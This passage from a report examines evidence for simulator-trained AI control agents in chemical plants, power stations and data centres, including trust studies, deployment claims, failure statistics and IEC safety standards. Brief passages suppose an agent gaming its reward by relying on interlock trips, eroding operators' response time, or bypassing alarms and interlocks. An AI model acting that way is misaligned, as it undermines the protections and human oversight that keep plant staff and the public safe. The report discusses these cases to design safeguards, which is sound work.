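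Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, report a larger comparison on the same simulator. They recruited 92 people, with a mean age of 25, and analysed data from 87 of them. One group had basic displays, the next also had alarm prioritisation, the third added on-screen procedures and the fourth added AI advice. The advice again helped with the two simpler faults. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference it made was that participants acknowledged more alarms. (The AI groups in the two papers seem to be largely the same people, so this is not an independent confirmation.)

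Each group compared had 21 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit during the flood. The group with alarm prioritisation, a much simpler aid, did make fewer errors in the flood than the group with basic displays (p = 0.034). But Amazu and colleagues list 31 tests for that pair of groups, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend saving AI advice for moments when operators lack time for ordinary procedures. But the evidence for the advice is weakest in the alarm flood scenario, where operators were under the most pressure.

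Experienced operators might do better or worse than these students. They know the plant and would probably spot bad advice sooner, but new advice could also disrupt their routines. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a power-grid experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where researchers sought people with substantial control-room expertise and put them in a realistic replica of a utility's control room. Because of COVID restrictions, the participants worked alone rather than in their usual teams, so they had no colleague who might question a recommendation.

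### Trust and well-placed trust

Suppose an operator reviews 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Before a demonstration, the operator accepts 70 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. After a smooth demonstration, the operator accepts 88 of the good ones and 9 of the bad ones. Trust has risen, and so has the share of correct decisions, from 75 to 89 per cent. But if accepting a bad recommendation does 50 units of harm and refusing a good one does 1, total harm has risen from 270 to 452 units. Trust is well placed only if the operator accepts good advice and refuses bad advice, so a study has to measure both.

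Surveys can track how much operators trust AI, but they can't show whether that trust is too high or too low. In Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026), 40 per cent of data-centre operators named fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from 2025. The share who expected greater efficiency fell from 58 to 52 per cent, according to Techstrong.it's report on the same survey. Respondents had the most confidence in AI for predictive maintenance and analytics, and much less in AI that controls equipment settings on its own. The survey had more than 800 respondents (01net, 2026), so chance probably doesn't explain the 11-point fall, although a different mix of respondents could have contributed.

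*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about language-model agents in software engineering. Four companies had experimental agents that went beyond what they used in production, and human review remained the check that people trusted. One participant from a safety-regulated company said that people need to know a tool's weaknesses before they can use it in daily work. People cannot learn those weaknesses from a demonstration that shows only successes.

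The interviewees' software companies have to spend time reviewing their agents' output, and there is more of it every month. Plant operators will recognise the problem. An agent that makes a recommendation every 15 minutes produces 96 a day, and reviewing them properly, at two minutes each, takes more than three hours. After a week of faultless recommendations, an operator has good reason to start approving each one in ten seconds.

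A smooth demonstration can therefore change people's behaviour while providing very little evidence. Suppose that an operator starts out 80 per cent sure that the agent is sound. A sound agent would get through a routine week without trouble 99 per cent of the time, and a flood-prone one 95 per cent of the time. After a faultless week, the operator should be

$$\frac{0.8\times0.99}{0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.95}\approx 81\%$$

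sure, which is hardly any change. Now suppose that a harder scenario, such as a stuck gauge during a feed change, is one that a sound agent handles 90 per cent of the time and a flood-prone one only 20 per cent. Seeing the agent handle it should raise the operator's confidence to about 95 per cent. The best scenarios are the ones that a bad agent would probably fail, and they are also the ones that an anxious sales team would leave out.

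Warnings don't seem to be enough to correct excessive trust. In tests of *CRiDiT* (2026), a system that tries to correct people's trust in AI while they use it, a fixed warning left measured trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 occasions when people trusted the AI too much. There were only 15 sessions, and the researchers had to recompute when trust was too high or too low because the logs contained errors. Still, a written warning that the agent can make mistakes probably won't undo the effect of a week in which it made none.

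Operators know things that no metric includes. They may remember that a valve sticks in cold weather, or that the night shift upstream always sends a slug of cold feed at two o'clock. They can see that an agent is saving steam by moving a valve 200 times a day, causing wear that the reward doesn't count. They can also be wrong, since an unfamiliar move may be an improvement. An objection should therefore lead to a simulated run or a small step test to settle it.

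### A demonstration plan for the tower

A plan for the distillation tower might involve 12 of its own operators, from every shift, and take place before the agent writes any set-points. The operators and process engineers choose most of the scenarios and the safety engineer chooses the faults. The developers can contribute a few, but they don't see the rest in advance. Everybody agrees on what counts as failing before the first run. The figures below are illustrative:

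| Scenario | Chosen by | Display | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten awkward nights from the historian | Operators | Replay | It moves steam or feed in a direction that nobody can justify |
| The states where agent and existing controller differ most | Process engineers | Replay, then simulated run | Its choice breaks a limit or has no physical explanation |
| A feed change twice the largest on record | Process engineers | Simulated run | The level leaves 40 to 60 per cent |
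| Purity results three hours late | Developers | Simulated run | It keeps correcting an error that it has already corrected |
| Level gauge stuck while inflow exceeds outflow | Safety engineer | Injected fault | It neither cuts the feed nor calls the operator within 10 minutes |
| Loss of steam during a feed change | Safety engineer | Injected fault | It raises the feed or fights the operator's manual moves |

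For the stuck gauge, the safety engineer switches off the simulated interlock so that it can't hide a failure. At the flows used in the earlier stuck-gauge example, the base overflows in 30 minutes, so calling for help after 10 minutes leaves the operator 20 minutes to act. TechTarget suggests asking of any industrial agent what happens when its data are stale or incomplete, and the late purity results test this.

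Each replay or simulated run pauses at critical moments, and every operator writes down what they expect the agent to do next. Comparing these predictions with what the agent does shows whether the operators are learning how it behaves. An operator who is often surprised in the final session isn't ready to supervise the agent, even if they like it.

The demonstration also needs a test. The developers prepare a second agent with a known fault, perhaps by removing the level penalty from its reward, and show operators both agents without labels. Each operator decides separately which one is flawed. At least 10 of the 12 must be right, which would happen only about 2 per cent of the time if they were guessing. If fewer succeed, the displays aren't informative enough and the operators' approval of the real agent means very little.

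Next, the operators use the agent's advice in the simulator. Each receives 20 recommendations, of which the safety engineer has replaced five with bad ones. The group fails if it accepts more than two of the 60 bad recommendations or refuses more than a fifth of the good ones. A group that accepts one bad recommendation in ten on average would pass this test only about 5 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the 60 decisions as independent, which is optimistic because each person makes five of them. The test is also easier than real work because a quarter of the advice is bad and everyone is alert, whereas an operator on a night shift may have seen nothing wrong for a month.

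The last simulator exercise switches the agent off during a flood of alarms. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* describes a precedent in which the operator of a simulated reactor and distillation column has two minutes to deal with a disturbance before an automatic shutdown. For this tower, the time limit should depend on how fast the base fills. The exercise fails if operators take noticeably longer to recover than they did in the same scenario before working with the agent. Repeating it every six months would show whether their manual skills are fading.

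The agent moves to shadow mode on the live tower only after this, and then to advisory mode. Nobody plants bad advice on the live tower. Each stage lasts until it has covered an agreed list of events, such as five feed changes and a gauge failure, because a quiet month shows operators little about how the agent behaves. Operators record a reason whenever they refuse a recommendation, and any operator who sees an action that looks unsafe can halt the trial until someone explains it.

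When the agent is retrained, operators review its behaviour again, at least in the scenarios the change could affect. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that people may assume an updated policy is better, even though updates can leave an agent unchanged or make it worse. The operators therefore see the old and new versions side by side on the same nights, without being told which is which.

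## Results from operating plants

The longest published run of a simulator-trained agent in a chemical plant seems to be at ENEOS Materials' butadiene tower in Yokkaichi, Japan. The agent has controlled two of the tower's valves for more than four years, and ENEOS and Yokogawa credit it with cutting steam use by about 40 per cent. Nearly everything known about the project comes from these two companies. Yokogawa sponsored a September 2026 article in Control Global, which reports a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at Yokogawa's users' conference.

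### The butadiene tower

The tower separates butadiene, which is used to make synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat supplies part of the energy and steam supplies the rest. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the outside temperature. The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control (the industry's name for model-based methods such as MPC).

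Sakura said that ENEOS didn't want to replace controllers that already worked well. The company chose the tower because it still needed frequent attention and had useful data, and because controlling it better would make a real difference to stability, quality and energy use.

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. According to Yokogawa's joint announcement with JSR (2022), the simulated plant was generated from the tower's design information, whereas Control Global reports that it was built from data from the actual plant. The engineers may well have used both, since design information alone would not account for fouled heat exchangers or sticking valves.

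Engineers first checked the trained agent against past data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. When operators accepted a valve setting during the six-month advisory phase, they typed it into the DCS. JSR assessed safety and Yokogawa built the system, so no outside body seems to have checked the safety assessment or the system.

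Closed-loop control began on 17 January 2022 with several protections in place:

- Rule-based limits restricted the agent's output.
- The existing DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active.
- The control system could work together with separate emergency shut-off and fire-protection systems.
- Operators could stop the agent and return to conventional control.
- The companies had planned how to respond if the AI system itself malfunctioned.

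The agent ran for 35 days, and according to Sakura there was no manual takeover and no off-spec product. However, an employee quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, recalled several phone calls from operators who asked if they could stop the agent because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The lack of takeovers therefore depended partly on how those calls were answered.

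After a maintenance shutdown, the agent returned to service for a year in which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. According to Yokogawa's customer story, this was a new version with higher stability, which started in April 2022 and drew on what the companies had learned from the first. But Yokogawa (2023), announcing the agent's formal adoption, lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, they conflict on whether the developers had to revise the agent to handle the changed plant.

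The plant now uses the agent routinely. The agent keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target, and staff want to narrow this to about 2 per cent with a new model.

### The 40 per cent

The 40 per cent saving in the 2023 announcement is narrower than the headline suggests, because a footnote defines the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level" under manual control. If that steam was a fifth of the tower's total, for example, a 40 per cent cut would reduce the total by 8 per cent. The announcement doesn't give the baseline or the total in tonnes.

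The comparison is also between two periods, so maintenance during the shutdown could have helped the tower take up more waste heat, whoever was moving the valves. Even so, 40 per cent is a lot for maintenance and weather to explain. The agent could plausibly have contributed because, as one employee pointed out, it can operate both valves at the same time and a person can't.

ENEOS could measure the saving properly by assigning days at random to the agent or the operators. If daily steam use varies with a standard deviation of 10 per cent and the days are independent, eight days of each would give the saving to within about 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The saving might well be below 40 per cent, because the staff say they have learned from watching the agent. The manual days would also give the operators some practice.

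### What failure-free hours establish

The rule of three, derived earlier for simulated runs, also applies to hours of operation. With no takeovers in 840 hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is 3/840 per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is

$$\frac{3}{840}\times 8760\approx 31$$

takeovers a year. An agent that needed rescuing every 12 days would still have had a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test untouched. If one of the worried operators had stopped the agent, the limit would have been about 49 a year.

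Four continuous years without a failure lower the limit to 3/4 of a failure a year, or one every 16 months. This is far better evidence than the original test, but still a weak guarantee against a serious accident. Lowering the limit to one failure in 100 years would take 300 years without a failure.

The figure of 0.75 assumes a constant failure rate, which requires the same agent in an unchanged plant, with the same mix of weather, feed and faults. The tower only partly meets these conditions. ENEOS replaced the agent's first version after the 35-day test. When the planned new model takes over, its record will start at zero, so after its first 35 days without a failure, the limit for that model alone will again be 31 a year. Engineers could reasonably give it some credit for its predecessor's record, but they can't use the rule of three to work out how much.

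The plant also changes. The first test took place entirely in January and February, so it couldn't reveal a problem that occurs only in summer. The longer record covers every season several times, but it may not include an unusual feed from a supplier or a fault that occurs once a decade. It also includes regular shutdowns, when the agent had nothing to control. If these took up a tenth of the time, the plant ran for 3.6 of the four years, and the limit rises to 0.83 per operating year.

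The definition of a failure also changed. In the first 35 days it was a manual takeover or off-spec product, but for the four years Sakura claimed only that there had been no "model-related problems". If a gauge froze and the agent followed the false reading, engineers might blame the gauge and not count the incident as model-related.

### Fadhili

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same learning algorithm on a more dangerous process. Several agents jointly control the unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. A liquid amine absorbs these gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the amine.

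The agents control the unit directly. In its announcement, Yokogawa (2025) describes training them in a simulator, then introducing them section by section, in three phases, until they controlled the core process. According to *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, engineers also used the simulator to test the agents against disturbances and at the edges of their permitted range. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place.

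Yokogawa reports that the agents cut amine and steam use by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by around 5 per cent, and that operators intervene much less often. It describes these results as initial, says a detailed evaluation is under way, and gives no baseline or measurement period. Yokogawa's president nevertheless said in the same announcement that the results had "already exceeded expectations".

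The amine and steam savings may be largely the same saving. If "amine usage" means the amount in circulation, circulating less also reduces the steam needed to regenerate it. Circulating less also leaves less amine to absorb a sudden rise in hydrogen sulphide, so some of the saving could come from running with a smaller margin. Readings of hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas before and after the agents took over would help to show whether it did, but the announcement doesn't include any.

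### Recommendations at Evonik

The German company Evonik uses models that only advise. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that Evonik's C4 business (chemicals with four carbon atoms, such as butadiene and butene) has introduced them at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One application is separating 1-butene by distillation, and the other is joining butenes into larger molecules.

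Evonik ran more than a million process simulations in advance and used them to build fast hybrid models of both processes. When the feed changes, the software searches for conditions that use less energy and still meet the product specification. It gives an answer in seconds, whereas a conventional simulation could be too slow to help during a shift. Evonik doesn't appear to have trained a policy by trial and error, but a search like this can still favour conditions whose performance the model overestimates, as happened in the vinyl acetate plant of Dake and colleagues. At Evonik, operators review the recommendations before changing anything.

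Evonik's researchers reported in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* that daily steam consumption was 6 per cent lower on average after the dashboard for the 1-butene tower came into use in late 2024, and that the product stayed within its specification. They compared the periods before and after, and were suitably careful to write that the dashboard "was associated with" the reduction. Daily steam consumption also depends on how much the tower produces, so a 6 per cent fall in production would by itself reduce it by nearly as much. Steam per tonne of product would be a better measure, ideally corrected for feed composition.

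A 6 per cent saving is also much harder to confirm than a 40 per cent saving. Under the same assumptions as for the butadiene tower, measuring a 6 per cent saving to within 3 percentage points would take about 85 days with the dashboard and 85 without.

Evonik has taken a more careful approach to measurement in a Singapore pilot it announced with Imubit (Evonik and Imubit, 2026), in which models trained on plant data advise engineers on catalyst life and operating strategy. The partners are setting performance baselines and measurement methods during the pilot, before Evonik decides whether to go further. This makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards, although Imubit, which sells the software, is helping to choose the measures.

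Evonik's engineers also plan to send the C4 models' results to the control system automatically. The 6 per cent figure would then no longer be a reliable guide to the models' performance, because it comes from a period when operators could reject bad recommendations. Knowing what share of recommendations the operators rejected, and why, would help to show how much they contributed to that figure.

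### An hour in a power station

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent for coal-fired power stations that trained partly in a simulator learned from operating records. The agent recommends settings for the coal mills, fans, air valves and cooling water, and operators carry them out. The developers, most of them at the Chinese technology company JD, report deploying it at four power stations in China.

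They trained a neural network on one to two years of data from more than 800 sensors. Its structure follows the process, from grinding the coal to burning it and raising steam. The agent then learned from a mixture of real records and simulated steps, with two protections against errors in the simulator. The first discards a simulated step if small random changes to the input cause large changes in the prediction. The second lowers the reward for combinations of state and action that are rare in the records:

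$$\hat r\ \leftarrow\ \frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,\max(0,\ l_p-p)}$$

Here $p$ is a score for how common the combination is, $l_p$ is the threshold below which the penalty begins, and $\kappa$ sets the penalty's strength. With $\kappa=1$, the penalty halves the predicted reward of a combination that scores 1 below the threshold. This is milder than MOReL's halt state, because the agent can still learn from an unusual action if its predicted reward is high enough after the penalty.

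The published accuracy figures for the simulator appear to contain a mistake. Its root-mean-square error is listed as 0.00065 and its mean absolute error as 0.00155, but a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the mean absolute error of the same predictions. The first figure may be the mean *squared* error, in which case the root-mean-square error is about 0.026. The simulator may still be more accurate than the four standard methods Zhan and colleagues compared it with, but its errors would be much larger than those in the table.

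In short trials of 1 to 1.5 hours at the Nanning power station, operators followed the agent's recommendations at three levels of output. The maximum gains in combustion efficiency over the starting value were 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per cent. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a per cent, if it lasted, would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

Taking the maximum makes the gain look larger than it is. If efficiency fluctuated around a constant value with a standard deviation of 0.15 per cent, the highest of 60 independent readings would on average be about 0.35 per cent above that value, which is more than the smallest of the three gains. Successive readings from a boiler aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller. Three other measures of combustion also improved in every trial, including the amount of unburnt carbon in the ash, so at least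 part of the gain is probably real. But the trials had no matching hours in which operators worked without the agent, and the operators may have been unusually attentive during a test. An hour is also too short to show much about performance over a year of changing coal and ageing equipment.

### Data centres

Zhan also led one of the most substantial published trials in a data centre, reported in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an agent on operating records and had it run air-cooling units in closed loop at a working data centre. In 2,000 hours of short and long experiments, they measured savings of 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy and no violations of the safety or operating limits.

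This is a stronger test than the hour-long trials in the power station, and it appeared in a peer-reviewed conference paper. But the developers measured their own agent, and four authors work for Global Data Solutions, a company in the project. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a violation are still consistent with up to about 13 violations a year, even if the agent was in control throughout. The paper gives its headline saving without a baseline, so readers can't tell from it how good the previous control was.

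This agent learned from records, so its results support offline learning more than training in a simulated plant. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a case closer to simulated-plant training. Meta's engineers combined historical data from thousands of sensors with simulated conditions the data centres had not yet experienced, and trained a policy to choose airflow set-points. They trained it offline because an agent learning on the live system might overheat the servers or breach service requirements.

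Google's cooling results are better known, but much of the evidence behind them doesn't involve a simulator. In 2016 its engineers reported a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy from following a neural network's recommendations. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues later criticised that claim as neither peer reviewed nor reproducible, and cut costs by 17.9 per cent in their own rigorously documented trial of model predictive control at Google's data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane at two other facilities, where an agent that learned from recorded data saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one and 13 per cent at the other.

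The better documented figures are much lower than 40 per cent, and they are a more sensible starting point for estimating what an agent might save. They don't show that the original claim was wrong, because they come from other systems and one of them measures cost.

### How far to trust the published cases

The main cases differ in almost every respect that affects how much their savings mean:

| Deployment | Agent's role | Compared with | Duration | Reported result | Source of the figures |
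|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS tower | Acts | Steam used to hold the level under manual control | 35 days, then over 4 years | About 40% less steam | ENEOS and Yokogawa |
| Fadhili | Acts | Not published | Not published | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Yokogawa, with Aramco |
| Evonik 1-butene tower | Advises | Period before the dashboard | Since late 2024 | 6% less steam per day | Evonik |
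| DeepThermal at Nanning | Advises | Start of each trial | 1–1.5 hours | Up to 0.31–0.52% higher efficiency | Its developers |
| Data centre of Zhan and colleagues | Acts | Not given with the headline figure | 2,000 hours | 14–21% less cooling energy | Its developers, some from industry |

The people who reported each result had helped to build, sell or buy the system. This doesn't mean they misreported anything, and a plant's owner has good reason to want accurate figures for its own steam. But companies have little reason to publicize disappointing trials, so such trials may be missing from the published results.

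This selection alone can make the average published saving much too high. Suppose that 100 plants try an agent, and their measured savings average 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 34 of them would measure an increase in energy use. If companies publish only savings above 8 per cent, about 12 cases would appear, with an average saving of 10.4 per cent. The published average would be about five times the true average, even if every company reported its measurement honestly.

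Clean safety records have the same problem, as clean simulated runs do when developers use them to pick a policy. If 20 plants had each run an agent with a true rate of 0.75 failures a year, one would probably have had four years without a failure, and its manager would be the most likely of the 20 to speak at a conference. The limit calculated for ENEOS may therefore be too low. (There is no sign that 20 such plants exist, but there is no public register of trials to check.)

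There seems to be no published account of an operating plant withdrawing a simulator-trained control agent because it had failed. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, since chemical companies publish very little about their AI projects, successful or not. The clearest published failures come from research sites. The Darmstadt agent lost its simulated advantage on the real heating network, and Mulayim and colleagues had to abandon the first version of their house controller. Researchers can publish papers about such failures, whereas a chemical company would mostly be advertising a problem to its customers and regulators. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments of learned cooling control lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms, even though data centres are probably the best documented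 of these industries.

The choice of process also makes the record look better. The butadiene tower was hard to automate, but its operators had managed it with one adjustment every 15 minutes. A process that slow usually gives someone time to notice a bad move and stop the agent. In a data centre, overheating can damage servers and interrupt service, but it doesn't release a toxic gas. Starting with processes like these is good engineering, but the results are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a reaction that can run away in seconds. Fadhili is the main exception, since hydrogen sulphide can kill, but it also has the least published detail.

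Finally, the protections around an agent can hide its mistakes. If an agent sends one dangerous command a month, and the limits and interlocks stop 99 per cent of them, it will send 48 in four years. The chance that none gets through is

$$0.99^{48}\approx 62\%$$

A plant with tight limits would probably have a perfect record even with a fairly bad agent. The record would still be good news for that plant, because its protections worked, but it would be a poor reason to install the same agent in a plant with looser limits.

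ENEOS's principle that the agent should never be the only safety barrier makes the plant safer, but it also makes it harder to judge the agent separately. To do so, engineers would have to log every command that a limit changed, every interlock trip and every time an operator stopped the agent. They could then run the original commands in the simulated plant to estimate what would have happened without the protection. None of the published accounts of the ENEOS tower or Fadhili includes these counts, although a modern distributed control system could record most of them automatically.

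## How safety standards and law treat simulated evidence

Engineers who follow the process-safety standards assume that routine control will sometimes fail dangerously, no matter who or what chooses the set-points. They install separate equipment to deal with the consequences rather than trying to prove that routine control is safe. An agent's record in simulation therefore counts for little in the safety case, even when it is excellent.

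The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in every industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants.

### How engineers argue that a plant is safe

The argument starts with a list of hazards. On the distillation tower, one hazard is that liquid fills the base, climbs the column and escapes as a flammable cloud. For each hazard, the team estimates how often something could start the sequence and decides how rarely the accident may happen, which depends partly on national law. It then assigns protection layers, such as an alarm or an interlock, until the numbers meet the target:

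$$f_{\text{accident}}=f_{\text{start}}\times P_1\times P_2\times\cdots$$

Here $f_{\text{start}}$ is how often the sequence starts, and each $P$ is the probability that a layer fails when needed. Multiplying them is valid only if the layers fail independently.

The safety integrity level (SIL) of an automatic safety function states how reliable it has to be. IEC (2003), in the first edition of IEC 61511, sets these bands:

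| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function that works continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

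Process plants rarely use SIL 4. If an analysis calls for it, the team has to consider making the process safer or adding other layers of protection instead.

Routine control can count as a layer of protection, because a good level controller prevents many disturbances from becoming dangerous. But unless engineers build the control system to the safety standard, they can only claim a risk reduction of less than 10, which is below SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The IEC points out that part of the control system may have caused the problem. The control system must also be separate enough from the safety system that it can't compromise the safety system.

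Suppose that an agent in the simulated tower stops 999 of every 1,000 disturbances from raising the level dangerously. That is a risk reduction of 1,000, yet the safety team may still claim less than 10. To claim more, it would have to bring the agent, and the computers it runs on, up to the safety standard. This would be very hard for a neural network. For one class of equipment, general-purpose programmable controllers that engineers adapt for SIL 2 functions because of their good past record, the 2003 edition rules out artificial intelligence altogether. (This is much narrower than a ban on AI in plants, and it doesn't apply to routine control.)

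A second edition, which replaced that text in 2016, keeps the ceiling of 10, according to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from the safety-engineering firm Kenexis. Engineers may also count no more than two parts of the control system in any one accident scenario, so if one part starts the accident, at most one other can count as protection. The podcast adds that a standby controller doesn't make a control system redundant. A second copy of an agent's policy wouldn't make the agent redundant either, since both copies would make the same mistake.

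### Thirty-four years without a failure

IEC also doesn't allow the hazard analysis team to assume that routine control has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, which is about one every 11 years.

That may seem harsh on a good agent, but its record could hardly prove anything better. By the rule of three, showing from operation alone that the rate is below this figure, with 95 per cent confidence, takes

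$$\frac{3}{0.00001}=300{,}000\ \text{hours}\approx 34\ \text{years}$$

without a single dangerous failure. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 54 years. The ENEOS agent's four years come to roughly 35,000 hours, which is less than an eighth of the way there.

Running the agent on 34 towers for a year would be a quicker way to collect evidence, but only if the agents and towers were practically identical. When engineers choose safety equipment based on past use, the IEC asks for evidence from similar operating conditions and physical environments. A manufacturer of level sensors can collect this evidence from thousands of identical units, but a policy trained in the twin of one tower is unique. Engineers can test an interlock by simulating a high reading and checking that the valve closes, but no such test covers every situation an agent might encounter.

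This is why the safety case relies on independent layers of protection. Their failure probabilities multiply, so even fairly ordinary layers together give a very low accident rate, and engineers can test each one in a reasonable time.

A fast simulator could run 300,000 hours in a day or two, but a clean result wouldn't change the hazard analysis, because the limit on the assumed failure rate applies however well the agent did. A bad result would change it, because the team can't go on assuming one dangerous rise in level every 11 years if the agent allows one every year in the twin.

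### One overflow through the layers

The figures for this example are invented, apart from the limits in the standard. The company wants an overflow no more than once in 10,000 years:

| Event | Chance | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| Level control fails and the base starts to fill | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| The operator misses a separate high-level alarm or reacts too late | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |
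| The interlock fails to close the feed valve | 1 in 200 (SIL 2) | Once in 20,000 years |

The tower meets its target with a factor of two to spare.

The plant then installs an agent, which finds a way to save steam by running the level at 58 per cent instead of 50. Both set-points are inside the clamp of 40 to 60 per cent from the first section. The alarm is at 70 per cent, and the level varies around its set-point with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the time the level spends above the alarm mark rises from about nine seconds a year to about 12 hours. Real levels don't follow a normal distribution exactly, but a small change in the average can still make a rare event routine.

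Suppose that a dangerous rise now starts twice a year. The frequency of an overflow becomes

$$2\times0.1\times0.005=0.001\ \text{a year}$$

or once in 1,000 years, which is ten times the target. The interlock is exactly as reliable as before, but the agent is calling on it 20 times as often.

During training, an agent may learn to use the interlock as a brake if the simulated interlock works and the only penalty for a trip is some lost production. If the agent saves 10 an hour and loses 500 to a trip every 100 hours, it still has a net gain of 500 over that period. The simulated interlock never fails, so the tower never overflows in the simulation. Developers can discourage the habit with a large penalty for each trip, and they should report the number of trips as well as accidents.

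An agent can also weaken the alarm layer by leaving operators less time to respond. If the alarm sounds when the base has 5 cubic metres of space left, and the base fills at 20 cubic metres an hour, the operator has 15 minutes. If the agent has raised the throughput so that the same fault fills the base at 30 cubic metres an hour, the operator has 10 minutes. If operators then fail three times in ten instead of one time in ten, the overflow frequency triples again, to about once in 330 years.

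Sharing a sensor is even worse. If a stuck gauge causes a fifth of the original tower's level-control failures, it causes one every 50 years. If the alarm and the interlock read the same gauge as the agent, none of them can detect the rising level. The tower then overflows once in 50 years instead of once in 20,000, unless somebody notices from other signs. IEC forbids this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

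Separate gauges don't remove the problem if they are the same type. If the deposits that block one gauge block all of them in 5 per cent of cases, this alone causes an overflow about once in 1,000 years. It would help if the agent could detect a bad reading, but the agents in the RISE sawmill test missed a drifting sensor, and the safety case can't rely on the agent for this anyway.

A language-model agent with the wrong tools could disable a protection layer directly, by raising an alarm limit or bypassing an interlock. The standard requires a key lock or password on bypass switches and protection against remote changes to smart sensors. The simplest precaution is to give the agent no write access to this equipment.

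Engineers can find out that an agent has changed the chance of an overflow before one happens. IEC requires plants to compare how often they need each safety function with how often the hazard analysis assumed they would. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous rise within six months is 63 per cent if such rises start twice a year on average, and 5 per cent if they start once in ten years. A single dangerous rise in the agent's first six months is therefore a good reason to reopen the analysis.

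The twin can give an estimate before the agent controls anything, but the estimate depends on how the level behaves far from normal, where the twin is based on the least data.

### Conditions for using a simulator

IEC allows simulation in a safety case. Any simulation or modelling tool that engineers use for any part of the safety work needs its own functional safety assessment, which can cover the tool's calibration, operating history and known defects. How thorough the assessment must be depends on how much safety relies on the tool.

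A twin that only trains an agent to save steam probably doesn't need such an assessment. It would need one if the team used it to show that an operator has 15 minutes to respond, or to estimate how often the interlock will trip. The assessment team must include at least one senior person from outside the design project, so someone other than the twin's developers can question the twin.

Simulation can't replace final validation. IEC 61511 defines validation as showing that the safety functions meet their requirements after installation, so someone has to test the actual sensor, logic and valve.

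The standard gives much less help with judging whether a model is good enough. NASA-STD-7009, the standard for models and simulations that NASA developed after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, is more useful for that. Engineers score a model from 0 to 4 on factors such as validation, the quality of its input data and how well they understand its uncertainty. There is no overall pass mark, and decision-makers weigh the scores against the consequences of being wrong.

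A model has to be scored for a particular use. A twin of the tower might earn a 3 for validation on steam consumption at normal flow but a 1 on flooding, because nobody has compared its simulated flooding with real flooding. Reporting an average of 2 would hide the flooding score, which is the only one that matters for this hazard. NASA wrote the standard for its own programmes, so a chemical company would adopt it voluntarily.

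Standards for AI in safety systems are still at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The tower is an example of the third case. But TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information and sets no requirements, so a developer can't claim that a simulated result complies with it.

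Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to include requirements. The German standards body DIN describes the first part's requirements for the same three uses on its page *Artificial intelligence* and says engineers should apply them together with existing functional-safety standards. The third part, which will give worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The draft can still change, so it would be premature to design a twin's test programme around it.

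In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies published guidance that deals more directly with plants. They recommend validating AI models in simulated environments before deployment, as one part of the staged testing described in the first section. They also recommend virtual controllers to speed up testing, but only when physical effects don't need modelling. For the tower, those effects are most of what an engineer wants to test.

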